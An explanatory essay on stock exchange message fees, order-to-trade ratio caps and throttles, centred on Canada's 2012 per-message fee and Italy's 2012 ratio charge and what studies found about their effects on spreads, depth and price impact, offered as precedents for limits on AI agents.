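# Exchange message throttles and order-to-trade ratio caps as precedents for limits on AI agents

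## Why automated traders send so many messages

Stock and derivatives exchanges limit how many instructions automated traders may send them. An exchange's computers collect orders to buy and sell and match them, but most orders never lead to a trade. *Algos gone wild* (Khomyn and Putniņš, 2021) cites a 2013 finding by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, that traders cancelled 96.8% of all orders before anyone traded against them, and 90% within a second. Regulators and exchanges in Canada, Italy, Norway, India, the EU and China have tried to reduce cancellations with fees, caps and speed limits.

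A message here means a new order, a change to an order, or a cancellation that a trader sends to an exchange. The order-to-trade ratio is the number (or volume) of orders a trader sends divided by the number (or volume) of trades that result. Rules differ on what counts as an order.

People who design limits for AI agents look at this history because agents, like automated traders, can act hundreds of times for every result someone wants, on systems that other people share. Exchanges have limited automated traders for well over a decade, and economists have measured the effects on everyone else in the market.

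### The order book

For each stock the exchange keeps a limit order book, a list of all the outstanding offers sorted by price. A trader who names a price and is willing to wait sends a limit order, which joins the list. A trader in a hurry sends a market order, which trades at once against the best offer there. Among offers at the same price, the one that arrived earliest trades first. A small book might look like this:

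| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Selling | $10.03 | 600 |
| Selling | $10.02 | 400 |
| Selling | $10.01 | 300 |
| Buying | $9.99 | 200 |
| Buying | $9.98 | 500 |
| Buying | $9.97 | 700 |

The spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, here two cents. Depth is the quantity on offer, here 300 shares at the best selling price and 1,300 across all three selling prices. Price impact is how far a trade moves the price. Someone who buys 500 shares at once takes all 300 at $10.01 and another 200 at $10.02, pays $10.014 on average, and leaves the best selling price a cent higher.

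Economists use these three measures to judge whether a market works well for the people who trade in it. They need all three because the spread can stay at two cents while the quantities available to trade shrink, which a pension fund selling 50,000 shares would notice but an investor selling 100 would not. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, therefore measured depth both at the best prices and over the five best price levels. For price impact, they compared the price one trade before a given trade with the price ten trades after it.

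### Fifty price moves, one trade

A market maker is a trader who keeps offers to buy and sell posted and earns the difference between the two prices. If one firm had posted both the offer to buy 200 shares at $9.99 and the offer to sell 300 shares at $10.01, it would make two dollars by buying 100 shares from one customer and selling them to another.

Now news arrives that makes the stock worth $10.05. The firm's offer to sell at $10.01 is out of date, and anyone who has seen the news can buy those 300 shares and gain four cents on each. If someone does, the firm loses $12, which is what it earns on 600 shares bought and sold in the ordinary way. Economists call this kind of loss adverse selection, and traders call it getting picked off. The firm can protect itself by cancelling and replacing its offers before anyone accepts them, or it can cover the losses by quoting a wider spread all day,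 which its customers pay for.

"News" mostly doesn't mean headlines. A move in an index future, in a competitor's shares, or in the same stock on another exchange is reason enough to reprice. A trade is a reason too. Citadel Securities' *Why Restricting Cancel Rates Can Increase Bid Ask Spreads* (2021) has the example of a firm that raises both its quotes after someone has bought from it: one of its orders traded, it cancelled the other, and its cancellation rate is already 50%. (Citadel Securities is a large market maker and has an obvious stake in the argument, but the arithmetic is fine.)

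Khomyn and Putniņš turn this into a formula. Let R be the number of changes per hour that make the market maker want to reprice, and T the number of trades per hour. Each change costs two messages, one for the buying offer and one for the selling offer, and so does each trade. Then:

order-to-trade ratio = (2R + 2T) / T

If a stock's price moves 50 times between two trades, the market maker sends 100 replacements in response to the moves and two more after the trade. That makes 102 messages for one trade, without any manipulation. Under RTS 9, a European Commission (2017) technical standard, a changed order counts as two, which roughly doubles the figure.

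The same stock may trade on several exchanges, and a market maker who can't tell where the next customer will turn up has reason to post offers on all of them. With ten exchanges, every price move takes 20 messages and the 102 becomes 1,020. The average US stock traded on about two exchanges in 1998 and on ten by 2018.

In the model, the market maker partly chooses R. It watches another source of prices as long as the losses it expects to avoid exceed the cost of the data and computing. That cost fell sharply between 1998 and 2018, as processors became 14 times faster and data storage became 2,000 times cheaper. Order-to-trade ratios in the US have risen more than tenfold since 2000.

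Differences across securities fit this explanation too. Khomyn and Putniņš sampled 241 US stocks in each year from 1998 to 2018, along with a growing number of exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. Stocks averaged about 17 order messages per trade, counting only messages that changed the best prices or the quantities there. The funds averaged 349, because the index a fund tracks is a near-perfect guide to its value and changes constantly. Higher share prices also lead to more messages. A 0.03% rise is 1.5 cents on a $50 stock, enough for a market maker to move its quote by one cent, but only 0.15 cents on a $5 stock, so the market maker leaves that quote alone.

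The formula predicts differences between exchanges less well. If market makers posted quotes on every exchange, each exchange would receive about the same number of messages, and the ratio would be highest where the fewest trades happen. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), with 41% of trading in the sample, had an average ratio of 41, while Nasdaq's Philadelphia exchange, with under 1%, had 158. Philadelphia's ratio was higher, as predicted, but only about four times as high, whereas the formula predicts about 45 times. Khomyn and Putniņš conclude that market makers post on several exchanges and skip some of the small ones.

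All of these are correlations. To get closer to cause and effect, they studied a change on January 24, 2002, when the NYSE began to show traders the orders in its book and Nasdaq, the rival market, changed nothing. Comparing NYSE stocks before and after that date would mix up the effect of the new display with whatever else happened that winter. So they used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group under a new rule with the change in a similar group without it. In an invented example, if the ratio rose from 10 to 14 in NYSE stocks and from 10 to 11 in Nasdaq stocks, the method would attribute three of the four points to the new display. They found that ratios rose more in stocks that traded mainly on the NYSE, as expected if more information leads to more repricing.

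The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. A shock that hits only one group in the same weeks will look like an effect of the rule. Much of the evidence on message limits comes from this method, so the choice of comparison group matters a good deal.

### Who sends them

*The diversity of high-frequency traders* (Hagströmer and Nordén, 2013) studies firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, using data from the Nasdaq-OMX exchange in Stockholm that distinguishes between traders. It divides these firms into market makers and "opportunistic" traders, who look for price gaps between markets or follow short-run trends. Market makers did 63 to 72% of the high-frequency trading, sent 81 to 86% of the limit orders, and had higher order-to-trade ratios than the opportunistic firms.

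Friederich and Payne explain why market makers send more messages per trade. A program that spots a price gap earns nothing until it trades, so its order count stays close to its trade count. A market maker also earns from trades, but it has to keep revising its offers while it waits for them. A limit on messages therefore constrains market makers before it constrains the traders who profit from their outdated offers. The Stockholm figures come from one exchange more than a decade ago, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere, but the reasoning isn't specific to that exchange.

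Heavy message traffic depends on market makers finding the business worthwhile. In mainland China they mostly don't, according to *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026). Investors there can't resell shares until the trading day after they buy them, exchanges pay no rebates to traders who post offers, and surveillance staff watch for rapid orders and cancellations. Fast traders therefore tend to accept other people's offers rather than post their own. In the US, by contrast, quote updates make up about 95% of order book events.

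The measured share of high-frequency trading also depends on how it is defined. *High-frequency trading activity in the EU* (2014), a report by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, puts high-frequency trading at 24% of the value traded when it counts only specialist firms, and at 43% when it classifies trading by how briefly orders last, which brings in the trading desks of investment banks. The share of orders is far larger under both definitions, at 58% and 76% respectively.

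Some cancellations have nothing to do with news. When several firms rush to post at the same price, small random delays determine the order of the queue. In the model in *Queuing Uncertainty of Limit Orders*, the orders at the back always lose money, so their owners cancel immediately. SEC staff also found spikes at regular intervals in cancellation times, and infer in the SEC's *Data Highlight* that some programs cancel on a fixed timer. In the last quarter of 2025, 57% of cancellations in the 100 largest US stocks came within a tenth of a second of the order, and 76% within a second, according to the SEC's *Conditional Frequency* figures.

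Some of the traffic is abuse. Quote stuffing means sending and cancelling large numbers of orders to slow down or confuse other traders. Rivals' computers fall behind as they process orders the sender never meant to trade on and knows to ignore. A message count alone does little to distinguish a burst of quote stuffing from a market maker's activity on a busy morning.

Khomyn and Putniņš tried to separate the two by calculating how high market making alone would push the ratio on 715 stock-days (one stock on one day) in November 2018. Actual ratios exceeded that benchmark on 17% of stock-days. They call the benchmark conservative because it assumes market makers watch a single outside price, when real ones watch many. However, the observed ratios are also understated, because they leave out messages deeper in the order book. The 17% are best treated as stock-days that merit a closer look,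 as a high ratio alone proves very little.

### Why regulators wanted limits anyway

The simplest complaint was that every message takes up computing power and bandwidth, at the exchange and at every firm that follows its data, and adds to the records regulators have to search. In 2013 the NYSE was taking in four to five terabytes of data a day. In June 2012 Giuseppe Vegas, head of the Italian market regulator CONSOB, told an Italian Senate committee that growing order numbers could endanger orderly trading because infrastructure capacity was limited. The European Union's *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014), known as MiFID II, later required exchanges to have enough capacity for peak volumes of orders and messages.

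Vegas also objected that if fast traders can withdraw their orders just before anyone trades with them, the book gives a misleading picture of how much is on offer, which helps manipulators. In the small book above, a slower investor who sees 1,300 shares for sale may be able to buy only 300.

Fast trading also raised fears of a crash. On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, asked a panel of outside experts for advice. The panel, the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), warned that order books can empty and prices can crash even without extraordinary events, simply because orders are so fast and numerous and can be canceled instantly. Competition between exchanges had also removed most of the old requirements for market makers to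 keep quoting, so some fast traders left the market when they became uncertain.

To deal with sudden price moves, though, the committee recommended trading pauses and bands that prices may not leave. *Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee Recommends Transformative Market Changes*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, instead describes the committee's proposal on messages as a way to make heavy cancellers pay for the message traffic and surveillance costs they cause, perhaps through a uniform fee based on the ratio of cancellations to trades. It isn't obvious that such a fee would keep market makers trading during a panic, when they reprice most often and would pay the most.

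These worries call for different rules. An exchange whose computers can't keep up cares about messages per second and has no reason to ask how many led to trades, while a regulator who suspects phantom offers cares about precisely that. Exchanges and regulators have used five main devices:

- A per-message fee is a charge on every message, with no free allowance.
- A ratio charge is a fee that a trader owes only on messages above a set order-to-trade ratio.
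- A ratio cap is a maximum order-to-trade ratio that a member firm of the exchange may not exceed, as under MiFID II.
- A threshold for extra rules leaves firms free to send what they like, but one that passes a set number of messages comes under closer regulation.
- A gateway throttle is a hard limit on messages per second at the point where a trader's connection enters the exchange.

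## A fee on every message: Canada in 2012

Canada's per-message fee began as a way to pay for a computer system. The Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada (IIROC), a non-profit body that oversaw investment dealers, monitored orders on the country's stock exchanges in real time and billed the industry for the cost. Until the end of March 2012, it split this cost by trading volume, so a dealer that handled 5% of the shares traded paid 5% of the cost, however many orders it had sent.

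The message traffic that IIROC had to process kept growing. According to the Ontario Securities Commission's *Notice of Commission Approval* (2012), IIROC proposed a new fee formula in November 2010, republished it in April 2011 and planned to start using it on April 1, 2012. From that date, IIROC divided the technology costs of its surveillance system among dealers by their share of messages, and its other market surveillance costs by their share of trades. It also counted each completed trade as a message.

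IIROC presented its new fee formula as a fairer way to share costs and did not state an aim of reducing traffic. IIROC (2012) expected 85% of firms to pay less and 15% to pay more. In 2010, according to Investment Executive, it had expected about 25% of dealers to pay more.

Heavy message senders also tended to trade often and in small sizes. IIROC studied traders with high order-to-trade ratios from August to October 2011. According to a summary on Mondaq, they made up 11% of all traders and accounted for 22% of the shares traded, 32% of the dollar value and 42% of the trades. Charging such a group by trades instead of shares nearly doubles its portion of the bill, before any message fees.

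### What a trade cost

In *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013) cite a briefing note by the bank CIBC that put the April 2012 charges at about $0.00022 per message and $0.055 per trade. (Amounts are in Canadian dollars, then worth about the same as US dollars.) They estimated that the old formula charged $0.022 on a typical 200-share trade, based on the roughly $1 million a month that IIROC had collected on about nine billion shares traded in Toronto. Exchanges also paid a rebate of $0.62 to $0.64 on 200 shares to any trader whose posted offer someone accepted.

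| Messages behind one 200-share trade | Message charge | Trade charge | Total | Share of a $0.62 rebate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0002 | $0.055 | $0.055 | 9% |
| 100 | $0.022 | $0.055 | $0.077 | 12% |
| 1,000 | $0.220 | $0.055 | $0.275 | 44% |

Under the old formula the cost was $0.022 in every row. The message charge exceeds the trade charge only above 250 messages per trade. A market maker who posts on one exchange and reprices 50 times between trades is near the middle row, and would have to post on about ten exchanges to reach the bottom row.

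The heaviest message senders in Toronto averaged about 250,000 messages and 5,000 trades a day in February 2012, or 50 messages per trade. At April prices, that activity would cost $55 a day for messages and $275 for trades. Under the old formula, it would have cost about $110 if every trade was for 200 shares. On that assumption, the trade charge added about $165 a day to their bill, three times as much as the message charge. Studies of the "message fee" therefore measure the combined effect of both charges.

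### What happened in April

Malinova and her colleagues had records from TMX Group, which owns the Toronto Stock Exchange, with an identifier on each message. They compared March with April 2012 for 248 companies in Canada's main share index, and used February's records to sort the 3,516 identifiers into groups. They labelled 94 as message-intensive because they were in the top 5% for both total messages and messages per trade. Another 125 handled orders for retail investors, ordinary people trading through a broker. They classed 109 as institutions because each had built up or sold off a net position of more than $25 million in at least one stock.

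The 94 message-intensive identifiers sent 82% of all messages. Offers they had posted accounted for 74% of their trading volume, so many were probably market makers, though some may have been programs working through a large client's order.

Total messages fell from 20.0 million a day in March to 14.6 million in April, and the message-intensive group's messages fell by about 31%. The paper's abstract reports a 30% drop in trades, quotes and cancellations, but that figure combines all three. Trades per minute in the average stock fell only 10%, from 6.0 to 5.4. Spreads, measured as half the gap between the best buy and sell prices, rose 9%, from 6.4 to 7.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent). That adds about 60 cents to the cost of a $10,000 order.

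### Who paid

In the 2013 version, institutions paid 0.49 basis points more on market orders. The estimate for retail investors was 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero. But almost half of retail volume came from limit orders, and after the fee, prices moved 0.94 basis points further against those orders within five minutes of a trade. Retail investors' overall return for the day, with any leftover shares valued at the closing price, fell 3.9 basis points, or $3.90 per $10,000 traded. Institutions earned 5.2 basis points more on their market orders despite the wider spreads, but their return on all orders showed no clear change.

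The finding about the cost of retail market orders changed between versions of the paper. A January 2015 abstract, *The Impact of High Frequency Traders on Retail and Institutional Traders*, still reported that this cost was unaffected. The three economists retitled the paper *Taxing high frequency market making* (2016). The 2018 version found a statistically significant rise of 0.9 basis points for retail traders, according to *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy 2018). The 2018 version also found that institutional orders using only market orders cost 4.9 basis points more.

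The later version probably used a different sample or measure. The 2013 estimate allowed for a rise of about 0.4 basis points at most, so better precision alone can't explain the change. Citing the study for what happened to small investors is therefore ambiguous without the year.

For institutions, a lot depended on the size of the order. Korajczyk and Murphy used IIROC's own records, about 60 billion messages from January 2012 to June 2013, and picked out 1.2 million institutional orders worth at least $100,000. They measured the cost of each as the gap between the average price the institution got and the price when it began. After the fee, the fixed part of the cost went up by 3.0 basis points, but the part that grows with order size fell by 14.5%. Their estimates imply:

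change in cost, in basis points = 3.0 − 0.98 × ln(order size / $100,000)

An order of $500,000 cost about $71 more than before, while an order of $5 million cost about $420 less. The break-even point was about $2.1 million. The 7% of orders larger than that made up about 45% of the institutional volume.

Korajczyk and Murphy's explanation is that a fast trader who notices a large order in progress can move its offers out of the way, and the fee made this more expensive. The rate at which trading costs rose with order size fell most, by 28%, for institutions whose past trades had been profitable. This is consistent with the 2013 finding that prices moved further against posted offers, because that finding concerns single trades over five minutes, while Korajczyk and Murphy measured whole orders that took three hours on average.

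Toronto had only about 62% of Canadian trading by value. Andrew Lepone and Alexander Sacco of the University of Sydney studied the 60 largest stocks on a smaller rival, Chi-X Canada, from January 2011 to August 2012. Messages, trades and order-to-trade ratios all fell after the fee. The spread that traders actually paid rose by 0.43 basis points in the largest quartile of those stocks and by 0.92 in the third quartile. Depth at the best prices fell across the sample, but it rose slightly in the Toronto data, from about $39,000 to $42,000 per stock.

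A difference between large and small exchanges makes sense because a message costs a market maker the same on either, but a small exchange offers fewer trades to cover that cost. Sapna Patel of Morgan Stanley predicted at a conference in May 2012 that the fees might put traders off smaller venues (Flanagan, 2012, *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate*). However, Lepone and Sacco's "before" period includes August 2011, when trading was exceptionally heavy around the downgrade of the US credit rating, so part of the fall in messages may be a return to normal. Their summary is public because Chi-X Australia (2013) attached it to a letter opposing a similar levy in Australia.

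### Why so small a fee had an effect

A market maker offering 200 shares loses $2 if the price rises by one cent and someone buys them at the old price. At $0.00022 per message, an update is worth sending if it lowers the chance of that loss by at least one in 9,000. The fee therefore gave traders little reason to drop any update that mattered, yet a large share of the traffic disappeared.

Malinova and her colleagues' explanation is that nobody knew the price in advance. IIROC divided a fixed cost by the number of messages the whole market sent, and billed firms afterwards. To predict the charge, a firm had to guess the total number of messages for about 4,000 securities and its own share of them. IIROC published historical counts of trades but not of messages. The charge also depended on how many messages rivals sent. For example, to recover $850,000 of monthly technology costs from 3.3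 billion messages, IIROC would charge $0.00026 per message. If the firms that sent 80% of those messages stopped, the rest would pay $0.0013 per message, five times as much.

Six weeks after the fee began, Elizabeth King of Getco, a large electronic market maker, said that some firms "were surprised by the magnitude of fees", mostly those on messages. Firms had some warning, since IIROC had given its members guidelines and pro forma invoices beforehand. But the invoices went to dealers, who then passed charges on to fast-trading clients, and the invoices couldn't show the unit cost because it depended on April's traffic.

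Uncertainty about the charge may explain why the first reaction was so sharp, but it can't explain a reduction that lasted into the summer, after the first bills in early May had shown traders what they owed. Korajczyk and Murphy found that high-frequency traders sent 21% fewer orders per stock in the three months after the fee began than in the three months before. Their findings on trading costs were similar when they used all the data up to June 2013.

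Less frequent updating is the explanation that holds up better, and the spread figures fit it. For a firm that sent 50 messages per trade, the extra charges came to about 4.4 cents per 200-share trade, or about 0.1 basis points on a $20 stock. Half-spreads widened by 0.35 to 0.49 basis points, depending on the measure, which is much more than market makers needed to pass on the fee. Prices also moved 0.82 basis points further in the five minutes after a trade than they had before the extra charges, as you would expect if posted offers were out of date more often. After these price moves, traders who posted offers kept less of the spread, even though it had widened.

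### Could it have been something else?

In April 2012, the dollar value traded in the average Toronto stock fell by 24%, from $19.3 million to $14.7 million a day, while the value traded per message barely changed ($267 against $263). On that measure, the drop in messages looks like part of a general drop in trading.

Other figures support the view that the fee reduced message traffic. Messages per trade fell from about 34 to 28, even though intraday prices moved slightly more than in March, which should have led to more repricing. The message-intensive group's share of all messages fell from 84.4% to 79.5%, although the fall was only 1.6 percentage points in the average stock once Malinova and her colleagues controlled for volatility. They also point to a chart of US message traffic that shows no notable decline at the time. However, the Canadian decline began in the last days of March,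 before the fee applied. Firms may have been reprogramming early, but an unrelated change that week would look the same in the data.

All three studies are weakened by comparing Canada before and after the fee without a comparison group, unlike research on Italy's charge, which began the same month. Malinova and her colleagues also used the start of the fee to estimate how much each drop in message-intensive activity widened spreads. That estimate assumes the new rules affected spreads only through those traders' messages, which is hard to defend because the charge per trade for small orders more than doubled on the same day. TMX Group (2012) also planned to move Toronto to IIROC's new surveillance system on April 1, but a change in the regulator's software seems unlikely to widen spreads.

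The fee is still the most likely cause of most of the lasting fall in messages. Spreads probably widened too, since the widening appears in three sets of data that overlap only partly. The studies can't show how much of it came from charging for messages and how much from charging more for small trades.

### The fee in 2026

IIROC's successor, the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), still charges by message. CIRO's *Integrated Fee Model* (2025) replaced the inherited fee rules on April 1, 2025, but kept both parts of the 2012 formula. The 2026 amendments listed on CIRO's *Fee Models* page concern other charges, and a proposed revision would add a fee for crypto trading platforms and keep the message fee.

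CIRO states the unit cost per message on invoices it sends within the first ten days of the following month, so a firm still learns the exact price of a message only after sending it. The original rules exempted registered market makers from some charges, but not the high-frequency firms that made markets informally. The 2025 revision changed a discount for qualified market makers, and the current sections on message and trade fees contain no such discount.

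## A charge on high order-to-trade ratios: Italy in 2012

Italy's main stock exchange, Borsa Italiana in Milan, began charging for excess orders on April 2, 2012, a day after Canada's new per-message fees for dealers took effect. Borsa Italiana based its charge on the ratio of orders to trades. Each firm could send 100 orders per trade for free and paid only for orders above that.

The exchange belonged to the London Stock Exchange Group, but the push for the charge came from CONSOB, the Italian regulator. According to The TRADE, a trading industry publication, CONSOB had asked the exchange in 2011 to curb the "excessive" numbers of orders that some high-frequency firms sent. In its *Annual Report 2012*, CONSOB described these firms' offers as "ghost liquidity" because they tend to disappear quickly when markets turn turbulent.

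Each day the exchange divided a member firm's new orders by its trades, across the roughly 250 stocks on the main market. Changes and cancellations didn't count, but a new order sent to replace a cancelled one did. All new orders counted equally, however far they were from the best price and whether they were for clients or the firm itself. The daily calculation made the rule stricter than a monthly one, because a firm couldn't offset a high ratio one day with a low ratio the next. On two much smaller markets, for small companies and investment vehicles, the allowance was 40 orders per trade.

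### A bill with a low ceiling

Each order above the allowance cost €0.01. The rate rose to €0.02 for firms above 500 orders per trade and to €0.025 above 1,000. No firm could owe more than €1,000 a day on the main market.

A firm that sends 200,000 orders and makes 1,000 trades in a day has an allowance of 100,000 orders. It pays €0.01 for each of the other 100,000, or €1,000 in total. That is the daily maximum, so any further orders that day are free. The table shows the bills for other order counts with the same 1,000 trades, assuming that each rate applies only to the orders in its own band, as with income tax.

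| Orders sent | Orders per trade | Bill | Bill without the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | €0 | €0 |
| 150,000 | 150 | €500 | €500 |
| 200,000 | 200 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| 600,000 | 600 | €1,000 | €6,000 |
| 1,947,000 | 1,947 | €1,000 | €37,675 |

The two higher rates had little practical effect because they could only affect firms that traded fewer than 250 times a day. A firm with 250 trades a day reaches the ceiling at 500 orders per trade, exactly where the second rate begins, and a firm with more trades reaches it at a lower ratio. The average stock in Friederich and Payne's Italian sample traded about 3,900 times a day, so few serious high-frequency firms would have traded fewer than 250 times.

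The ceiling also weakened the incentive for firms far over their allowance to send fewer orders. A firm slightly over its allowance saved a cent for each order it dropped, but a firm that made 1,000 trades and sent two million orders would still have owed €1,000 after dropping one million of them. To lower its bill, it would have had to send fewer than 200,000.

### Seven firms out of ninety

In *High Frequency Trading. Definition, Effects, Policy Issues*, Caivano, Fratini and colleagues (2012) at CONSOB calculated the order-to-trade ratios of all the exchange's member firms over the four months before the charge. According to Friederich and Payne, seven of perhaps 90 firms averaged more than 100 orders per trade. Four of them were far above everyone else, and the highest averaged 1,947. The CONSOB researchers applied the new rates to these data and found that three firms would have paid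 most of the money.

After April 2, the average order-to-trade ratio fell from between 30 and 200, depending on the day, to 10 or less, and the exchange collected almost nothing from the charge.

If this is a simple average over 90 firms, a single firm at 1,947 adds about 22 points to it, while seven firms at 100 would together add about eight. A fall to 10 is therefore roughly what you would expect if the heavy senders cut back to just under their allowance and everyone else carried on as before. The fall shows that the charge changed the behavior of the firms it was aimed at, but not how much total traffic fell.

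### Why a small charge may have been enough

A firm that paid the maximum every trading day would owe about €250,000 a year, which is not much for a large trading firm. Friederich and Payne suspect that firms were responding more to the regulator than to the charge itself. CONSOB had asked for the charge and could have asked for a higher one. The exchange knew which members exceeded the threshold, and there were few enough of them to telephone individually. Friederich and Payne present this as a guess and have no evidence of any such calls. Firms that feared further measures were right, since Italy introduced a tax on fast order changes in 2013.

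The charge wasn't trivial for every firm, though. The average trade in the Italian sample was worth about €5,800 and the average spread was 13 basis points, so a market maker earned at most about €3.80 on a trade, before losses to better-informed traders. The firm in the worked example would pay €1 per trade, about a quarter of that. A firm with 20,000 trades would pay five cents per trade and could ignore it. The charge could therefore explain why a mid-sized firm changed its behavior, but not why a dominant one did. Four of the ten specialist high-frequency firms that CONSOB examined made 90% of that group's trades, and Friederich and Payne think they are probably the same four firms with the extreme ratios. If so, the firms with the extreme ratios had the weakest financial reason to change.

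It may also have been cheap to comply. In July 2012 Friederich and Payne wrote a pilot study for the British government, the Government Office for Science's *Order to trade ratios and their impact on Italian stock market quality*. They quote the German exchange Deutsche Börse on the need to rein in "stupid algos", and a representative of trading firms who complained of thousands of "nonsense" messages. A firm whose program sent orders to no purpose could fix the program once and save the charge every day. (It could also get under the line by making more trades, however small, because the ratio ignored their size.)

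If waste were the whole story, the rest of the market should hardly have noticed the charge, or should have benefited from it.

### Thinner order books

Friederich and Payne tested this with 51 Italian stocks that made up about 94% of trading by value in listed Italian companies. They paired each one with a French, German, Spanish, Dutch or Belgian stock of similar size and turnover, and compared the two groups over the two months before and after April 2. The Canadian studies lacked this difference-in-differences design. The comparison group matters here because spring 2012 was a tense period in the eurozone debt crisis.

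Spreads widened slightly in both groups, by amounts too similar to tell apart. The quantity on offer in Milan shrank, and prices there moved further when people traded:

| Measure | Change that Friederich and Payne report | Same estimate, relative to Italian stocks' own starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | No clear change | No clear change |
| Depth at the best prices | −20% | −16% |
| Depth over five price levels | −30% | −22% |
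| Depth at the best prices, larger stocks | −40% | −26% |
| Price impact over ten trades | +45% | +43% |

The last column needs explaining. The regression estimates separate starting levels for the foreign and Italian stocks, and the published percentages appear to use the foreign level as the base. Italian stocks started with somewhat more depth, so the same loss is a smaller percentage of their starting level. The difference between the two starting levels isn't statistically clear, but the smaller figures are probably the better measure of how much depth Italian stocks lost. The direction and statistical significance of the results are the same with either base.

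The 45% rise in price impact was small in absolute terms. Before the charge, the price moved about one basis point against a trader over ten trades, and afterward it moved about one and a half. On €10,000 of shares, the difference is about 45 cents. The increase matters mainly to institutions that split a large order into hundreds of trades, since each trade makes the later ones slightly more expensive.

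The charge could reduce depth without widening the spread because orders well behind the best price rarely trade. They add to the order count but almost never to the trade count, so a firm that wants a lower ratio drops them first and keeps competing at the best price. This fits the larger loss of depth over five price levels. In heavily traded stocks, enough other traders compete to offer the best price that the spread stays narrow anyway.

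CONSOB suspected that much of the displayed depth was never real. Friederich and Payne argue against this, citing their price impact results. If nobody could have traded against the vanished orders, their disappearance should not have changed the cost of trading. Instead, each trade moved the price further, which suggests that investors had been trading against some of those orders.

In June 2012 the American exchange operator Direct Edge began to penalize firms that averaged more than 100 messages per trade over a month. It dropped the program at the end of August and told the SEC that the penalty might have discouraged firms from posting offers at several price levels in less active stocks. Direct Edge competed with other exchanges for orders, so it had commercial reasons to abandon the penalty whatever the effect on depth, but it described the same side effect that Friederich and Payne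 measured.

### No rescue from rival exchanges

Milan had a little over 80% of the electronic trading in Italian stocks. Most of the rest was on the newly merged BATS Chi-X Europe, which had about 15%, and Turquoise, which had 2%. The charge didn't apply on either, so firms could have moved their quotes there and left investors no worse off overall.

Some trading moved from Milan to other venues, but not enough to make up for the fall in Milan. Friederich and Payne combined the order books of all the venues and found that depth at the best prices still fell, by about three-fifths as much as in Milan alone. Total turnover fell by a little under 10%, compared with 10 to 14% in Milan. Milan's share of trading slipped from 81.7% to 78.7%, while the equivalent share for the matched foreign stocks stayed at 66%.

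Friederich and Payne offer two explanations. Traders on the smaller venues may have taken their prices from Milan, so their order books thinned when Milan's did. Or the same few firms may have made markets on every venue, with too little competition to force them to keep quoting in size. Either way, a rule that affected perhaps seven firms on one exchange reduced how much everyone could trade on every venue. Designers of similar limits therefore can't assume that only heavy users will be affected.

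### How far to trust these results

Total message traffic changed much less than the ratios did. Friederich and Payne counted every change in price or quantity at the five best price levels, about 53,000 per Italian stock per day before the charge. After adjusting for volatility and company size, this count rose by about 12% in Italian stocks and by 27% in the matched foreign ones. The charge may have slowed growth in quoting, but the statistical evidence for this is weak, and the effect is much smaller than the collapse in CONSOB's average. Some of the orders that disappeared may have been outside the five best price levels. Some firms may also have started changing existing orders, which the exchange didn't count, instead of cancelling them and sending new ones.

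Other changes in Italy that spring and summer could have affected the results too. According to The TRADE, Borsa Italiana planned to move its order-matching computers back to Milan and switch to new trading software at the same time, in the second quarter of 2012. A change in the exchange's speed could alter how fast traders quote, regardless of the charge. If the switch came late in June, it would have missed the main two-month window. Friederich and Payne got the same results when they extended their data to four months after the charge, but that longer window probably includes the switch. It also includes July 23, when CONSOB banned naked short selling (selling shares without first borrowing them) in Italian banks and insurers. The fall in depth in the first two months is therefore better evidence of the charge's effect.

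The evidence that Italy's charge widened spreads comes from Friederich and Payne's pilot, the Government Office for Science version of their study. In that version, spreads widened by about 7% more in Italian stocks than elsewhere, and quoting activity even rose relative to the comparison group. But the pilot had only about three weeks of data after the charge, interrupted by Easter, and compared 64 Italian stocks with 44 of the largest companies in Europe without matching them. With matched stocks and a longer window, Friederich and Payne no longer found the wider spreads, but they still found a fall in depth.

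### A later study that found little

The charge's effect is harder to detect over a longer period. Gunther Capelle-Blancard (2017), in *Curbing the growth of stock trading*, compared Italian with German stocks from 2011 to 2013 and concluded that neither the ratio charge nor Italy's later taxes on financial transactions had a meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility. The working paper, Capelle-Blancard (2015), gives the full estimates, which use one observation per stock per day for 100 Italian and 120 German stocks. The regression has separate terms for the charge in April 2012, the tax on share trades in March 2013 and its extension to derivatives that September.

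The two studies agree more than their headline findings suggest. Neither finds an effect on spreads. When Capelle-Blancard reran the analysis on a four-month window like Friederich and Payne's, he also found a fall in trading value, which faded only over longer periods. The drop may have been temporary, with slower traders or adjusted programs replacing the lost trading.

But a three-year window also makes a small effect harder to detect. Capelle-Blancard had no order book data and so couldn't test depth, where Friederich and Payne found their strongest result. The closest substitute is a liquidity ratio, the value traded in a day divided by that day's percentage price change. It averaged about €85 million for large Italian stocks, meaning that €85 million changed hands for each 1% move. After the charge it fell by an estimated €16 million, with a margin of error of about €23 million either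 way. If price impact rose by 45%, you would expect this ratio to fall by about 31%, or €26 million, which is well within that margin. The two measures differ, since price impact covers ten trades and the ratio a whole day, but a test this imprecise can't rule out the effect that Friederich and Payne found.

The comparison group is also a problem, because Capelle-Blancard treats German stocks as free of any such charge but notes that Deutsche Börse adopted a similar one in 2012. If the German charge reduced liquidity too, comparing the two countries would hide part of the Italian effect. Friederich and Payne also included German stocks in their comparison group, but alongside stocks from four other countries. France, Belgium and the Netherlands are less of a problem, because Euronext, which runs their main exchanges, had charged for high ratios for years, so nothing changed there in April.

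Among medium-sized and small Italian stocks, Capelle-Blancard did find a clear fall of about 23% in trading value after the charge, but turnover as a share of the company's available stock didn't change. A fall in Italian share prices would lower the value of the shares traded without changing their number, so this may have little to do with the charge.

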